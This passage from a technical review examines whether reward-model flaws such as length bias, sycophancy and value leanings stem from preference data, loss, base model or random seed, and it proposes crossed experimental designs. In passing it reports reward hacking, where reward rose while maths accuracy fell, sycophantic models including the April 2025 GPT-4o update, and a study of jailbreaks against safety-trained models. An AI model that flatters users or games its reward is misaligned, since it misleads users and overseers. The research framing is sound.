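Going by the last row, 0.6 is a reasonable guess for reward models, but it is probably too high. Afrin and Shihab had no true quality scores, so they measured errors against another reward model. They prove that random noise in the reference model's scores looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel.

The correlation also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that the same 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when each answer counted as right or wrong, 2.3 to 3.8 when they compared the panel's spread of answers with the spread among people, and 4.2 to 6.5 on a measure of how varied the errors were. For a shared flaw, we would want to know how often two base models develop the same leaning after training on the same pairs, and errors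 on individual questions are only a stand-in for that.

### What ensembles of reward models show

An ensemble is a group of models whose scores developers combine, usually by averaging, in the hope that individual errors will cancel. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), an early study of reward model ensembles, also tested how much variety different sources of randomness provide. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, a number that determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then trained five reward models from each run with different fine-tuning seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

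In one test, each reward model or ensemble picked the best of up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared these picks with ordinary outputs. The picks of single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles of five models that shared a pretraining run and 90% for ensembles of five models from different pretraining runs. A new pretraining seed thus provides more variety than a new fine-tuning seed, and agreement among reward models that share a pretraining run is especially weak as independent evidence.

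Some flaws persisted even in the more varied ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one such ensemble, the share of outputs containing lists rose to about half, as it also did with three of the ensemble's five reward models used alone. Lists made up only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in the preference data, so counting them would not have revealed a preference for lists. The five reward models shared their preference pairs, loss, network design and source of web text. The increase in lists could have come from any of these, or from reinforcement learning itself.

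Later work found the same limits with more varied models. Afrin and Shihab's average of five reward models picked a correct maths answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used evaluators built on four base models from different developers, but accuracy on maths problems eventually fell while the average reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result on how fast ensembles improve as they grow, but it assumes the reward models are independent draws from one distribution. An error common to every draw stays in the average no matter how many reward models are added.

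Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as those of accurate models in a world where lists really are one point better. Finding the flaw requires an outside standard, such as human judgements of counterfactual pairs.

### When the flaw changes with the seed

Sometimes a flaw appears under one random seed and not another, although the data, loss and network design are the same. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this kind of problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data like the training data but behave differently from one another on other data.

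Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summary pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two of them from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

If a flaw appears under some seeds but not others, the data and the loss permit it but do not require it. The data may still be at fault, because the preference pairs may lack cases that would rule the flaw out. For example, if no pair sets a short correct answer against a long wrong one, a reward model that tracks length can fit the data as well as one that tracks correctness, and the seed may determine which one training produces. Adding such pairs should remove the flaw under every seed, whereas if you only choose a seed that avoids the flaw, it can return in the next training run.

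The size of a flaw and where it appears can also have different causes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of pretraining data had the largest influence on how often small safety-trained models failed to refuse harmful requests, while the individual pretraining run mattered far more for which requests got through. If reward models behave similarly, two trained with different seeds could have the same average length bias but show it on different prompts.

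Variation between seeds also gives a baseline for other comparisons. In the prefix study, the accuracy deviation for gender ranged from 4.2 to 13.9 points across the seven base models. Before attributing that spread to the base models, one would want to know how much the deviation varies when the same base model is trained with different seeds.

### Which replication would add most

By the formula, adding another similar model contributes little. With a correlation of 0.6, seven models are equivalent to 1.52 independent ones, and an eighth raises that to 1.54. If the eighth model's errors were independent of the others' and the average gave it a suitably larger weight, the total would rise to 2.52, about sixty times the gain.

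The most informative replications would therefore change something that nearly all base models share. One option is to use a base model that is not a transformer, such as Mamba, which processes text by updating a running summary instead of looking back over every earlier token. All the reward models in the studies above are transformers, and published language reward models built on Mamba-style networks are hard to find. But Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that such models may not add enough variety, perhaps because they learn from much the same text as transformers.

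A better test would probably use base models pretrained on disjoint data, such as one trained only on web pages and another only on printed books. If reward models built on both had the same flaw, it would be hard to attribute the flaw to any particular body of pretraining text. Among these studies, the five T5 runs come closest to this test because each saw a different sample of text, but all the samples came from a single web corpus.

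A version of this experiment that needs less training could use existing models. Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models in several sizes. At one billion parameters, it has three pretraining seeds for each of 25 corpora, all with the same network design. Many of the corpora draw on the same web crawls, so they are far from disjoint. Still, training a reward model from each of the 75 base models on the same preference pairs would show whether a flaw varies more with the corpus or with the seed.

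## What experiment would separate data, loss and model?

Training reward models from all 75 DataDecide base models, with the same preference data and loss, would show how much a flaw depends on pretraining, but not how much it depends on the preference data or the loss. Comparing all three requires a crossed, or factorial, design. The experimenter trains reward models with every combination of dataset, loss and base model, and repeats each combination several times with different random seeds.

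The smallest useful version trains reward models with every combination of two datasets, two losses and two base models. The datasets could be an ordinary set of preference pairs and a balanced version in which the longer answer wins exactly half the time. The losses could be Bradley-Terry and one alternative. This gives 8 combinations, or 40 training runs with five seeds each. Three datasets, three losses and four base models, also with five seeds each, would take 180 runs.

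The crossed design is worth the extra runs. Starting from the usual recipe and changing one component at a time needs only four combinations, or 20 runs, but it compares five runs on the balanced data with five on the original data, whereas the crossed design compares 20 with 20. Changing one component at a time also can't show whether changing the loss would still help once the data were balanced.

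Forty runs need not take long. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, timed the training and testing of a small reward model built on Gemma 2B, with 10,000 training examples. It took 4,755 seconds on an older graphics processor, so 40 runs would take about 53 hours. They recommend a much faster method, in which the language model processes each answer once and the experimenter stores the resulting list of numbers, called an embedding. A small separate network then learns to turn embeddings into scores. Training and testing that network took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, so 40 runs would take under 20 minutes. But the base model stays frozen, so this method would not reveal any flaw that develops as training changes the base model's weights. A sensible plan would be to screen many combinations this way and then train the most interesting ones in full.

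### Measuring the flaw and not the accuracy

Each run should end with a test on the same counterfactual pairs. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is a bad substitute, because those pairs usually come from the same source as the training data. If the longer answer wins in 60% of the held-out pairs, a reward model can gain accuracy by favouring length, and balancing the training data could lower its accuracy while fixing the flaw.

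High accuracy can even be a sign of a flaw in the data. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compared its method with an earlier one, LoRe, using LoRe's public code and identical data, splits and seeds. The code prepared the data in a way that made the two answers in every pair distinguishable by formatting alone. After the paper corrected the procedure, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from.

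### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a reward model picks the longer of two equally good answers 80% of the time. An experimenter tries balancing the data, changing the loss, and doing both, with these (invented) results:

| | Bradley-Terry loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 80% | 55% |
| Balanced data | 55% | 50% |

An unbiased model would score 50%, so the flaw is 30 excess points. Balancing the data removes 25 of them under the Bradley-Terry loss but only 5 under the changed loss. The main effect of balancing is the average of these two reductions, 15 points, and the interaction is their difference, 20 points. Without an interaction, balancing would remove 25 points under either loss, and the two repairs together would lower the rate to 30%, a strong preference for short answers.

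An interaction like this can arise simply because the data contain a slight preference for length and the loss amplifies it, so that the excess is the product of the two. If each repair divides the excess by six, one repair reduces it from 30 points to 5, and both reduce it to 0.8, which few experiments could distinguish from zero. The repairs interact when the excess is measured in points but not in ratios, since each divides it by six whether or not the other is made. A claim that two components interact therefore has to specify the scale.

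Interactions are also harder to measure than main effects because, in a two-by-two experiment with equal numbers of runs per combination, their standard error is twice as large. Equal precision therefore takes four times as many runs. If the rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, five seeds per combination give a standard error of 1.8 points for a main effect and 3.6 for the interaction. That is enough to detect an interaction of 20 points, but one of 5 points could easily be noise.

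Which loss works better can depend on the data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, used stored embeddings to run 12,000 experimental set-ups across six base models, two datasets and different amounts of training data. They compared the Bradley-Terry loss with a classification loss, which takes each answer separately and predicts whether it won its comparison. An existing reward model supplied the labels, so they could choose how many to get wrong, from about 5% to 38%. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classification loss's performance fell less as errors increased. Neither loss was better in general, and averaging over the error rates would have hidden why. They measured the overall quality of the answers that each reward model selected, so the study doesn't show how any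 particular flaw responds.

### Can the blame be divided?

In the invented example, a developer who balances the data first will remove 25 of the 30 excess points, and changing the loss afterwards will remove only 5. This developer will probably conclude that the data were to blame. A colleague who changes the loss first will remove 25 points with that change and 5 by balancing the data, and will blame the loss, although both have measured correctly.

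One way to settle the argument is a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among several players. It averages what each player adds over every order in which they could join. There are two orders here, so the data's share is (25 + 5) / 2 = 15 points and the loss's share is (5 + 25) / 2 = 15. The shares always add up to the total, which is 30 here. They equal the main effects when there are two components but can differ from them when there are three, because Shapley's rule gives extra weight to what a repair achieves when it comes first or last.

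Shapley's rule is a reasonable way to share credit, but it throws away what a developer most needs to know. Three quite different situations produce the same shares:

| Situation | No repair | Data only | Loss only | Both | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either repair nearly suffices | 80% | 55% | 55% | 50% | 15 and 15 |
| Each repair does half the work | 80% | 65% | 65% | 50% | 15 and 15 |
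| Neither works without the other | 80% | 80% | 80% | 50% | 15 and 15 |

Balancing the original model's data would remove 25 points, 15 points or nothing, depending on the row. A share of 15 is the average reduction from a repair when a coin toss decides the order of the repairs. It matches the effect of a single repair only in the middle row, and it does not mean that half of the flaw is located in the data.

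In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that such divisions are misguided in principle. He was criticizing attempts to split human traits such as IQ into a part due to genes and a part due to environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can count the bricks each has laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to work out each man's share of the wall from the amounts of mortar and brick.

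Researchers usually avoid this problem by asking instead how much of the variation in a population is associated with differences in genes and how much with differences in environment. They answer this with an analysis of variance. Lewontin objects that the answer depends on which genes and environments the population contains. A trait can vary entirely with genes in one population and still change completely when the environment changes, which is why some inherited metabolic disorders can be treated.

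The same objection applies to reward models. If all the models in a collection use the Bradley-Terry loss, the loss explains none of the variation between them, no matter how much it contributes to the flaw they share. Adding more extreme datasets to a crossed experiment would make the data look more important without changing how the flaw arises.

Lewontin thought researchers should study the norm of reaction, a table that gives the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The two-by-two table above is a small example. The analysis of variance can replace the whole table only when effects are additive, as they are when each repair removes half the flaw. He also warned against assuming that effects are additive just because a study found little interaction, since the study may have covered too narrow a range of conditions.

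A developer can still ask which change would help a particular model. For the model that starts at 80%, whichever repair comes first removes 25 points and the second removes only 5 more, so it makes sense to begin with the easier one. Lewontin held that the purpose of analysing causes is to guide interventions. The philosopher Robert Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, starts from the common view that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case, though one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. Northcott considers the analysis of variance the wrong tool even for comparing their effects across a population. A local answer is good enough for a developer with one model to fix, provided that they ask again after changing anything else.

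### Texture bias in image classifiers

Researchers in computer vision faced the same problem before reward models were common. People recognise objects mostly by shape, but many image classifiers rely on texture. For example, they tend to label a picture of a knife with elephant skin as "elephant". These classifiers were convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of an image, and nearly all were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos. The bias could have come from the photos, the training objective or the type of network.

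Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, varied the data, the loss and the model. They tested on 1,200 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. These images serve much the same purpose as counterfactual pairs. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they defined shape bias as the share that matched the shape, so a score below 50% is a texture bias.

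Researchers trained two networks, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50, on each of several objectives. In supervised training, the network learns to predict an image's label. With the rotation objective, it learns to predict how far an image has been rotated, and with the exemplar objective, it learns to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. The researchers then retrained only the last layers on ImageNet's labels so that every network could classify objects.

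| Objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 14.4% |

Hermann and colleagues describe the effects of objective and network as largely independent, because the objectives came in a similar order on both networks. But switching from supervised training to the rotation objective raised shape bias by 17 points in AlexNet and 10 in ResNet-50. With only one figure for each combination, we can't tell whether that gap reflects an interaction between objective and network or random variation between seeds. Every combination in the table remained biased towards texture.

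Changing the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours, blurred the photos, added noise, and cropped them less tightly, since a tight crop often cuts off an object's outline. With stronger versions of these changes, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 55.2%, and training three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Over the same steps, ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%, so anyone judging the changes by accuracy would have rejected them.

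The effects of these changes also overlap, much as those of the two repairs do in the invented example. Alone, colour distortion added 6.3 points of shape bias, blur 5.7 and noise 11.2. These gains sum to 23.2 points, but the three changes together added 16.6. Noise added only 5.4 points when it was applied after the other two. Hermann and colleagues call the effects additive, and each step did help, but the gain from noise depended on whether the other changes were already in place.

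An objective called SimCLR trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 37.0% with SimCLR, compared with 21.9% with supervised training. But SimCLR also uses heavy cropping, colour distortion and blur. When Hermann and colleagues gave a supervised network the same altered images and training schedule, its shape bias was 40.4%. The increase therefore came from the altered images and training schedule rather than the objective.

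They conclude that the statistics of the training data matter most. Their evidence supports this well for the alternatives they tried, but they combined several changes to the images and could only swap one objective for another. A more radical objective might have changed the ranking.

### Two language models, two datasets

A crossed experiment on language models led to the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They measured each bias by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question. For example, one version mentioned 74% before the model had to choose a percentage, and the other did not.

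Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each had a published version fine-tuned on its own dataset of instructions and model answers, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5, and these versions showed some biases in opposite directions. The researchers fine-tuned both base models on both datasets with three seeds each, a procedure they call cross-tuning. Models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases if the dataset caused them, while models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining did.

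The models clustered more by base model than by dataset. A standard measure of how well groups hold together, with a maximum of 1, was 0.104 for groups sharing a base model, 0.028 for groups sharing a dataset and 0.014 for random groups. The same pattern appeared in models that other people had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. But 0.104 is far below 1, so even models that shared a base model differed a good deal. The effect of the data may also depend on the base model, because the choice of instructions made a visible difference to OLMo and hardly any to T5.

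This result is consistent with the one on texture. OLMo and T5 differ greatly in pretraining text, size and network structure, while Flan and Tulu-2 are both collections of instructions with good answers. Which component matters most depends on how different the alternatives are, as we would expect from Lewontin's argument. Neither study involved reward models, and neither shows which component would matter most with preference pairs.

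### Several changes at once

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows that a flaw can reach users when nobody can test every combination of changes before release. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates the result. The changes in this update included some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

In its assessment of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the changes "had looked beneficial individually", but this doesn't establish that harmless changes interacted to become harmful together. OpenAI acknowledged that none of its pre-release evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, so a change could have looked beneficial because it scored well on other things, while making the model slightly more sycophantic. Several small increases could have added up to a noticeable one without any interaction, or the feedback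 signal could have caused most of the increase.

OpenAI's explanation had already shifted by then. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes its first statement, which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Withdrawing the update reversed every change at once, so it didn't help to choose between the explanations. Testing every combination of the three named changes would require training 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the model and measuring sycophancy in each. A smaller first step would be to train the full update three more times, leaving out a different change each time. That would show which omission helped most, but if either of two changes was enough to cause the problem, leaving out only one of them wouldn't help.

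### Changes that bring others with them

A crossed design separates data, loss and model only if the experimenter can change one without changing the others, which is difficult with reward models.

The SimCLR problem returns whenever a new loss needs new labels. For example, the Bradley-Terry loss uses choices between two answers, while regression losses use numerical ratings, so *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) had to collect choices for answers that already had ratings before it could compare the two on matched data. Some differences remained when *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) trained 40 models with each loss on these data. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass through the data and the regression models made two, and the Bradley-Terry data left out pairs that the judges couldn't separate.

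Losses designed to remove a bias often use extra information. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but adds a penalty if a second network can predict the unwanted feature from the reward model's hidden states. Training that network requires a label for the feature on every pair. A computer can label length by counting words, but someone has to supply the labels for sycophancy. If the new loss reduces the flaw, the improvement may come from the labels. A fairer comparison would also use the labels when training the plain Bradley-Terry model, for example to balance its data.

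Unequal tuning is harder to notice. If an experimenter spends weeks adjusting a new loss but runs the old one with default settings, any difference in the results may come from the tuning as much as from the loss. Ahrabian and colleagues guarded against this by trying ten learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) for every base model under each loss. But even when both losses are tuned equally for accuracy, the comparison may still be unfair when it comes to the flaw. Hermann and colleagues found that higher learning rates gave more shape bias, even though accuracy depended little on the learning rate itself. Two settings could therefore be equally accurate but differ in the flaw, and the experimenter might mistake that difference for an effect of the loss. It would be safer to measure the flaw at several learning rates for each loss.

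Balancing the data usually makes the dataset smaller. If the longer answer wins 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, the experimenter has to discard 2,000 of the pairs it won, which leaves 8,000. Christian and colleagues found that additional preference data reduced the biases that reward models had inherited from their base models, whereas the source of the data made little difference. A smaller dataset could therefore leave more of an inherited bias in place and make balancing look less effective than it is. The experimenter can control for this by training the comparison model on 8,000 pairs as well, drawn at random so that the longer answer still wins 60% of them. The experimenter should also check which prompts the discarded pairs came from. If long answers win mainly on requests for explanations, balancing will remove many of those requests, and the two datasets will differ in subject as well as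 in length.

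## How much of a flaw comes from the base model or the way the score is read?

When two reward models learn from the same preference pairs with the same loss but start from different base models, a consistent difference between them points to the base models. Christian and colleagues used this comparison to study which values reward models favour. The difference they found shows how a leaning from pretraining can affect the scores, and roughly how much preference data removes it. This difference is not strictly a flaw, because nobody has stated how a reward model should rank love against freedom.

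### Love and freedom

A reward model can score any text as an answer, even a single token. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as the reply. All the replies answer the same prompt, so it makes sense to rank them by score. The researchers did this with two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. Variants of "Love" scored highest in the model built on Google's Gemma, while variants of "Freedom" scored highest in the one built on Meta's Llama.

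They then tested ten public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To save computing time, they mainly scored words from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled to measure two kinds of value. Agency words concern a person's own goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("friends", "love").

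The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern flipped when the question asked for the worst thing, which makes it hard to explain by something like word frequency. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations, conventionally a medium effect. It was only a relative difference, because even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

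The public models on their own make a poor experiment. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama models have 3 to 8 billion, and the models come from several developers with different training methods. Any of these factors could have caused the difference.

### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited the difference, the base models should show it too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same 54 prompts. They found the same split, with the same reversal for "the worst thing". The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so instruction tuning can't be its only source.

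They also searched for the words on which the two base models differ most. The obvious measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, but this picks out junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. They therefore weighted it by the average probability:

difference = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. If Llama gives a token 50% and Gemma gives it 5%, the weighted difference is 0.275 × 2.30, or 0.63. A junk token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a quadrillion has a log ratio of 13.8, but its weighted difference is about 0.000000007.

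To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure ranked all ten at the top. They then applied it to Llama and Gemma, using the "greatest thing ever" prompt and all of the roughly 85,500 tokens their vocabularies share. "Freedom" came out at the Llama end of the ranking, and "love" came second from the Gemma end, after a formatting mark. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary.

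Christian and colleagues used the same measure to compare every Gemma 2 model from 2 to 27 billion parameters with Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion, in 21 pairs. "Freedom" leaned towards Llama more than "Love" did in all 21, and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. The imbalance in size among the public reward models may therefore have exaggerated the difference between them, but it can't explain the direction of that difference.

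### How much preference data does it take?

For a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. In each comparison, they trained both models on the same preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings, and saved each model every 1,000 steps. One dataset had about 77,000 pairs, and the others were samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second source.

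On the 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the first saved checkpoint. It narrowed over the first four checkpoints and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training, without closing. Each model had moved towards the other. The Gemma model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered its score for "decision". In the prefix study, by contrast, base models with different preferences ended up favouring the same prefixes.

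More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, which had mostly closed by the end of training on roughly 100,000 pairs. But a reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's did. Its distance from the Llama model, if anything, grew during training on the 77,000 pairs, and it was still there after 106,000. The amount of data needed to remove an inherited leaning therefore depends on the base model, and nobody knows how much Qwen would need.

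These figures probably don't carry over directly to other training runs. Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might erase a leaning sooner. They also appear to have trained each combination only once, so their results can't show how much the gap varies between random seeds.

One-word answers are also an unusual test. Preference data consist mostly of full answers, so they may have little effect on how a reward model scores a single word. A bias inherited from the base model could remain in those scores after fading from the scores of ordinary text. Earlier searches for high-scoring replies of up to nine tokens showed similar patterns, which is reassuring, but nine tokens is still much shorter than a typical answer.

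### A gap that survived 630,000 pairs

In 2024, Yang and colleagues released the Llama and Gemma reward models that still differed after more than 630,000 pairs. They trained the models on about 632,000 pairs with a modified Bradley-Terry loss, then on the Skywork dataset with the ordinary one. For the modified loss, they kept the part of the network that predicts the next token and added a term that penalised the network for losing its ability to generate text.

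The added term contains nothing about love or freedom, so it can't have created the gap. But it could have preserved the gap by keeping the hidden states close to the base model's. That would be an interaction between loss and base model, in which the leaning comes from the base model and the loss limits how much the data can change it.

Alternatively, these base models might have kept their leanings on this data under the ordinary loss too. Christian and colleagues' own runs are some evidence against this, since the ordinary loss nearly closed the gap with a sixth as many pairs. But those runs also used different data, and the Qwen result shows that extrapolating from one set-up to another is unreliable. Training Llama and Gemma on the same 632,000 pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would settle the matter. Until then, the gap is good evidence that the base model has an influence,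 but we can't attribute the gap's persistence to the base model alone.

### Three base models, one pipeline

Values are a special case because the preference pairs may contain little about them. Fein and colleagues measured flaws in the stricter sense. The company Skywork built three of their five reward models with the same pipeline, starting from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. A fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also started from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth was the older DeBERTa model.

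To test for sycophancy, they selected multiple-choice questions that the reward model got right when the user offered no opinion. They then added a wrong suggestion from the user and counted how often the reward model sided with it. For length, they used the maths problems with concise and padded correct answers.

| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Prefers concise correct answer to wrong one | Prefers padded correct answer to wrong one |
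|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 75.2% | 67.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 49.5% | 83.7% |

The two models built on Llama 3.1 8B have the same structure, size and pretraining, but AllenAI's favoured answers that agreed with the user's mistake 27.5 points more often than Skywork's. Padding lowered the accuracy of AllenAI's model by 25 points and Skywork's by only 7.5. Within the Skywork pipeline, replacing Llama with a Qwen model of the same size changed sycophancy by 7 points and the accuracy lost to padding by 6. For both flaws, the pipeline made more difference than the family of the base model. A pipeline includes both the preference data and the training settings, so these comparisons don't show that the data is the cause. Still,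 all four models trained on curated data penalise padding.

The base model's effect on sycophancy looks small partly because the results are averaged across subjects. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model sided with the user's mistake 51% of the time and its Qwen 8B model only 25%. On PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, the order reversed, with 12% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. The choice between Llama and Qwen therefore matters a good deal, but which is more sycophantic depends on the subject. AllenAI's model, however, was more sycophantic than Skywork's Llama model on all four sets of questions.

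Size also affected sycophancy. Qwen 0.6B was more sycophantic than Qwen 8B on every set, by 13 to 34 points. This may reflect a lack of knowledge more than a stronger tendency to agree. More of a small model's right answers are lucky guesses, and a guess leaves little to outweigh the user's suggestion. Size made almost no difference to the effect of padding, which was a loss of 12 points for the small model and 14 for the large one.

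Even the least sycophantic of the five reward models sided with the mistaken user on 24% of the questions it could answer correctly. Comparing base models can explain why another model's rate was higher, at 43%, but not why all five have the flaw.

A further test by Fein and colleagues found a shared preference that probably doesn't come from each reward model's own base. They measured how typical an answer is of a particular language model by comparing the probability that model gives it with the probabilities from nine others. If reward models inherited a preference for their base model's style, each should favour text typical of that base. Skywork's Qwen3 8B model barely did, with a correlation of 0.06, and its scores correlated more with how typical the text was of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17). All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. One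 of them, the DeBERTa model from 2023, is older than Qwen2.5, so it can't have learned from Qwen2.5's answers. Perhaps text that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5 is better on average.

### Deleting a flaw from the hidden state

The edit that reduced DeBERTa's length bias, deleting one direction from the hidden state, also let Fein and colleagues test which other flaws are as easy to remove. To find the direction for length, they fed the model padded and concise correct answers, averaged the hidden states of each group and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p that separates long answers from short ones. They then removed the part of each hidden state h that lies along p:

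h_new = h − (p · h) p

The readout is a linear layer with weights u, so the new score is u · h − (p · h)(u · p). Replacing u with u − (u · p) p and leaving the hidden state h unchanged would give the same score, so the edit means the readout no longer depends on the direction p.

The edit for length worked well. After it, AllenAI's model scored a padded correct answer above a wrong one 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy on concise answers hardly changed. A second edit targeted hedging. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and after the edit the drop was close to zero. Bias towards answers in a particular position shrank in some of the models.

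The edit did not fix sycophancy. On one set of questions, it lowered the rate at which Skywork's Qwen 8B model sided with wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%. But on questions the model had got wrong by itself, it also lowered the rate at which the model accepted a correct suggestion, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction evidently represents agreement with the user, whether or not the user is right. In AllenAI's model, the edit raised the rate of siding with mistakes on maths from 75.6% to 88.7%.

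Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and position are simple biases, while sycophancy and sensitivity to style are complex ones. As evidence, they trained a classifier on the hidden states to tell two groups of answers apart, deleted the direction it used, and trained another. Separation by length fell from 0.84–1.00 to 0.51–0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The evidence that sensitivity to style is complex is weaker, because separation by style also fell close to chance after one deletion, from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62.

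Preference data and pretraining can lead to the same representation, so we can't assume that simple biases are shallow habits from the preference data and complex ones are something deeper from pretraining. A base model probably has a direction for length, since length is useful for predicting text. The readout may come to use that direction because longer answers were preferred in the data, or because the direction overlaps with another feature of the preferred answers. In both cases u · p is not zero, and the same edit removes the effect.

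The same kind of edit reduced both DeBERTa's bias toward padded answers and the newer models' bias against them, two biases that presumably have opposite causes. In DeBERTa, the preference for padded correct answers over wrong ones fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about level with concise answers.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue formally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that edits like this one remove the association between a feature and the score on a chosen set of test answers. That association may differ from the feature's causal effect on the score. The repair may also fail once a chatbot is trained on the edited reward. In one experiment, they subtracted a length penalty from a Skywork model's scores and trained a chatbot on the result. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty.

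### Changing only the readout

The deletion test alters a readout after training. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, changed it before training and kept the data, the Bradley-Terry loss and the base model the same. Their explicit reward models use the standard linear layer on the last hidden state. Their implicit ones have no such layer and take the score from the language model's own probabilities:

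explicit score = u · h(prompt, answer)

implicit score = β × ln( P_now(answer) / P_start(answer) )

P_now is the probability that the language model being trained gives the answer, P_start is that probability before training, and β is a constant. The implicit score is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

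To see why the two might behave differently, Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some new answer. They assumed that only the final layer learns. For the explicit model, the change is proportional to

h(new) · ( h(chosen) − h(rejected) )

A training step raises a new answer's score if its hidden state is more like that of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. The words affect the score only through the hidden state, which tends to capture meaning. This suggests how a base model's leanings could get into the scores. The word "Love" may never occur as an answer in the preference data, but each training step still moves its score, by an amount that depends on where the base model places it. Two base models that place it differently will end up with different scores after training on identical pairs.

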